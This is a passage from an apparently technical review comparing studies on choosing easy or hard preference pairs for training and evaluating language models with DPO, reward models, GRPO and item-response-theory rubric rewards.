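The drop in reasoning comes mostly from training on less data, since training on random pairs lowered the score nearly as much. Training on hard pairs gave better results than training on random ones for hard chat and safety on all four datasets. For reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, it did so on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points. Selecting hard pairs therefore helped most outside the domains where answers can be checked. But RewardBench's chat and safety pairs mostly contain recognisable flaws, so these results don't measure the effect on questions of taste or values.

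*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained copies of a model on one half of the data and measured the loss on the other half, repeating this with new splits until each pair had three scores. They counted pairs with a high average loss as hard. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of this gain reflects longer answers. After a correction for length, Mistral's win rate rose by 12.0 points and Llama's by 6.7.

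Wrong labels could explain why training on hard pairs does harm. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This didn't help, so they concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. The test is weak, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would make 70% wrong. A better test flipped only the labels of pairs where a reward model scored the rejected response higher, and it raised Mistral's win rate by just 0.6 points.

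The examples in the paper suggest a mixture of causes. Near the point where more data stopped helping, the pairs were labeled correctly but required long sums or translation from Japanese into Filipino. One of the hardest pairs appears to be mislabeled. Its prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text, but the answer labeled as better is an excited message about World Cup tickets, and the rejected answer is "Yes."

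Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

Dropping hard pairs can also lower a model's mathematics score. Mistral scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easier half of the pairs. Part of the fall came from correct answers in the wrong format, and keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6%. Filtering training data this way may remove checkable questions first, whereas shortening a test by discrimination risks removing questions of taste. Gao and colleagues didn't measure the effect on subjective prompts separately.

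*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tried to isolate difficulty from other influences by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. A pair is easy if the oracle's scores for the two answers are far apart. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), especially with small base models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full data. Because an oracle gives each answer one true score, this definition of difficulty cannot represent a pair on which people's values differ.

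Two other studies also favour large gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, got more accurate reward models from three open models by filtering for pairs with large, consistent preference differences. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that DPO gave higher AlpacaEval win rates when trained on 5,000 pairs with large score gaps than on 5,000 with small ones.

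### Whether the definitions resolve the conflict

| Study | A pair is hard if | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A separate, already trained model has a small or negative implicit gap | Hardest 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | Copies of the model, trained on other pairs, have a high loss | Easiest 50% to 60% |
| Wibisono and colleagues | The oracle's scores for the answers are close | Easiest 20%, in the headline result |

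The implicit gap and the held-out loss are nearly the same measure, because the loss is −log σ(gap). If a single model scored the pairs, those with the smallest gaps would have the highest loss. Qi and colleagues therefore keep the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues drop, and the definitions alone can't explain why both report gains.

Qi and colleagues tested a version of the rival method, and it did about as well as random selection. But they kept only 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs also hurts. The comparison shows that the hardest tenth can beat an easier tenth, but not that hard pairs would improve a training set that already contains the easier half.

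The oracle's score gap measures how much the two answers differ in quality, not how hard the pair is for the model. Gao and colleagues found that score gaps from GPT-4 and from a reward model hardly differed between pairs with low and high held-out loss. For example, a long sum has one clearly better answer, but a small model can still get it wrong.

A short calculation shows how large oracle gaps and small model gaps could both be useful. Suppose annotators choose the better answer with probability q, and the model being trained gives that answer probability p. Averaged over the annotators' possible verdicts, the loss pushes the score gap towards the better answer with a force of

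q − p.

If a model is undecided (p = 0.5) and the true gap is 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model gives q = 0.55 and a push of 0.05. If the true gap is 3, q is 0.95 and the push is 0.45, nine times as strong. But if the model already gives the better answer in that same pair a probability of 0.95, the push is zero. The most useful pairs are therefore easy for the oracle and hard for the model. Selecting pairs by the oracle's gap raises q, and selecting them by a model's own gap lowers p.

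This could reconcile the oracle result with that of Qi and colleagues, but it leaves out the limit that Gao and colleagues found. Training a small model heavily on a correct but very hard pair may teach it to memorise the verdict without learning the skill behind it.

### How a pair's value depends on the model

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a pair's value by its influence, an estimate of how much training on the pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set. The paper approximates influence as the dot product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient over the validation set. Influence is high when both gradients would change the model in the same direction.

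One study computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and trained the models further on each third. Training on the lowest third made performance on unseen pairs worse. The highest third helped at first, but then the models overfitted, with ever larger gaps on some pairs and smaller ones on many others. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

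Computing exact influence took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters, so it was replaced with two measures that took five minutes, the implicit gap and the difference in loss between the model and a copy trained on the validation set. Training only on pairs in the middle range of both measures used 50% to 64% of the data, and the average win rate over the untuned starting model was 13.58 points higher than when training on all the data. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate was 84.0% with the selected pairs, 77.6% with all pairs and 64.3% with the dropped ones.

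Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's quality depends on the model, and that a pair that helps one model may harm another. The sets selected for different models overlapped only partly, with more overlap within a model family. In a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordering made for a 3-billion-parameter one. The ordering still helped, but slightly less than the larger model's own. Qi and colleagues found that the choice of scoring model hardly mattered, with overall RewardBench scores between 74.9% and 75.9% for three scorers. The dependence is real but may be modest among models of similar size.

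Influence, like the correlation r that Land and Bikel used to screen test items, measures whether a pair agrees with the rest of the data, so both can penalise minority preferences. If most validation pairs favour thorough answers, a pair from someone who likes short ones will have a low or negative influence, like a pair with a wrong key. Zhang and colleagues describe pairs with low influence as probably noisy or ambiguous. Their prompts are general instructions and their results are averages for whole benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the method removes minority preferences.

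### Random selection of 20 pairs

Selection may matter in a different way when there are very few pairs. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had a language model read 20 preference pairs and write principles that explain the verdicts. They then turned these principles into a prompt for an unchanged model, either as a paragraph describing a persona or as a numbered list. A judge compared the prompted model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on about 1,000 pairs.

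One of their datasets contains psychotherapy responses rated on clinical features, and it is one of the few tests of pair selection in a domain that depends on judgement. The others in the comparison cover code, code security, technical questions and factual humility. The table shows how often the judge preferred the prompted model to the DPO model.

| How the 20 pairs were chosen | Persona: five-dataset average | Persona: therapy | List: five-dataset average | List: therapy |
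|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 60% | 47% | 11% |
| Highest-quality chosen answers | 52% | 16% | 48% | 9% |
| Lowest-quality chosen answers | 46% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
| Largest quality gap | 58% | 32% | 47% | 23% |
| Smallest quality gap | 52% | 20% | 58% | 58% |

With the persona prompt, random selection did best by a wide margin, and every curated set did badly on therapy. With the list, pairs with small gaps did best, and random pairs did very badly on therapy. Averaged over both formats, random pairs did only slightly better than small-gap pairs, at about 58% to 55%.

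The results are also unstable. With random selection and the persona prompt, the win rate on factual humility was 93% with 20 pairs and 27% with 30. On therapy it went from 60% to 47%. When results vary this much between sets of pairs, it is hard to credit any one selection rule. The experiment still shows that curation doesn't reliably help, and that an overall average can hide a large loss on a subjective domain. Curation may fail to help because 20 pairs chosen for the same property illustrate too few of the principles behind people's preferences.

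### Pairs a judge gets right some of the time

In reinforcement learning, a model can try the same problem repeatedly, so its success rate can measure the problem's difficulty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses get the same score, the group provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses will include both successes and failures only about 8% of the time, compared with 99% for a problem it solves half the time.

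*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that hard examples gave the largest gains under GRPO because the model continued to get mixed results on them for longer, while it soon solved the easy ones every time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on mathematics problems of medium difficulty worked best. It beat training on the full data by 0.5 to 1.0 points, while training on hard problems alone did 1.1 to 11.2 points worse. The two results are compatible if the useful hard problems are those a model sometimes solves. Both studies used single prompts with automatic rewards, so they don't test preferences.

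*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to preference pairs. Its judge lists the differences between two answers, turns the important ones into criteria, applies the criteria and names a winner. The researchers collected about 109,000 pairs from general, mathematics and code datasets, and kept those on which a much larger model agreed with the key. They used 50,000 of these pairs to teach the judge this format. The judge then gave eight verdicts on each remaining pair, and they kept the pairs it got right two to six times, drawing 5,000 of them for GRPO.

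The rule keeps pairs with an observed success rate P between 0.25 and 0.75, where the variance P(1 − P) is at least three quarters of its maximum. These would also be the most informative pairs for measuring the judge if all pairs had equal discriminations and no guessing floor. But with a floor of one half, a judge that guesses is right four times out of eight on average, and its verdicts provide almost no information about its ability. Item information peaks at a success rate of 0.81, or between six and seven right out of eight. The rule therefore keeps many pairs that measure the judge badly, even though their mixed outcomes give GRPO a training signal.

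The rule also ignores discrimination. It would keep a condolence pair on which the judge chooses at random because neither note is better, and also a mathematics pair that the judge can only partly evaluate. This could help keep subjective pairs in the selection, but the earlier requirement that the larger model agree with the key removes some of them.

The judge's definition of a material difference also matters. Chen and colleagues count a difference as material if it affects facts, reasoning or explicit instructions, and treat style as immaterial unless the prompt specifies one. The difference between a formal and a warm condolence note doesn't clearly fit either category.

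The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, up from 84.2% and 73.5% before reinforcement learning. The main experiments vary the reward and keep the filter fixed, so they don't show whether the two-to-six rule contributed to the gain. A further test on human preferences excluded pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

### Item response theory for rubrics

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* does fit a discrimination, though for rubric criteria instead of pairs. A rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not. The usual reward is the share of available points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as an item and each answer as a test-taker with quality z. The probability that the answer meets criterion j is

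P_j = Φ(a_j(z − b_j)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A network predicts a_j and b_j from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it as the model improves. If G_j is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is the value of z that maximises

Σ_j [G_j log P_j + (1 − G_j) log(1 − P_j)] − z²/(2s²).

The last term comes from a prior that pulls quality towards zero, with standard deviation s.

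Suppose a medical rubric has an easy criterion, advising the reader to see a doctor (b = 0), and a hard one, naming a drug interaction (b = 2). Both have a = 1 and are worth one point, and s = 1. An answer that meets only the easy criterion gets a reward of 0.43, and one that meets only the hard one gets 0.62. The two answers would tie on points. They would also tie under a logistic curve, because the two criteria have the same discrimination.

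Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on two science datasets, one medical dataset and one general dataset. With the new reward, the model met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than with the points reward. The gains were larger on hard medical and science criteria (2.8 to 5.6 points). For two other models, the average hardly changed (−0.2 and +0.1 points). Each result comes from a single training run.

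Discrimination contributed little to predicting verdicts. When the researchers predicted each verdict from the others, a randomly chosen met criterion got a higher probability than a randomly chosen unmet one 79.5% of the time. When every discrimination parameter (a) was fixed at 1, the figure was 79.4%.

The fitted curves were more useful for reducing the amount of judging. The researchers measured how many criteria a judge could skip while the training signal stayed 95% correlated with the full rubric's. Random selection let the judge skip 10%, selection by discrimination alone 13%, and selection by information, updated after each verdict, 21%. Difficulty matters here, as it did for shortening a test. A model trained with half the criteria, chosen by information, came within 0.1 points of one trained on the points reward with every criterion judged.

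This reward replaces rubric points, which are a judgement of how much each criterion should count, with discriminations, which measure how closely each criterion tracks the others. A safety warning could be worth many points and still have little effect on the reward if good and bad answers include it equally often. On these datasets the score based on rubric points also rose, from 73.8% to 75.5%, so the model didn't neglect important criteria on average.

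Yazdani and colleagues didn't report separate results for value-laden prompts. Their model assumes that every criterion becomes more likely to be met as a single quality rises. But a rubric on caring for an elderly parent might have one criterion for respecting duty and another for personal freedom. If answers that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, a single quality can't describe both. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that such rubrics would need several qualities.
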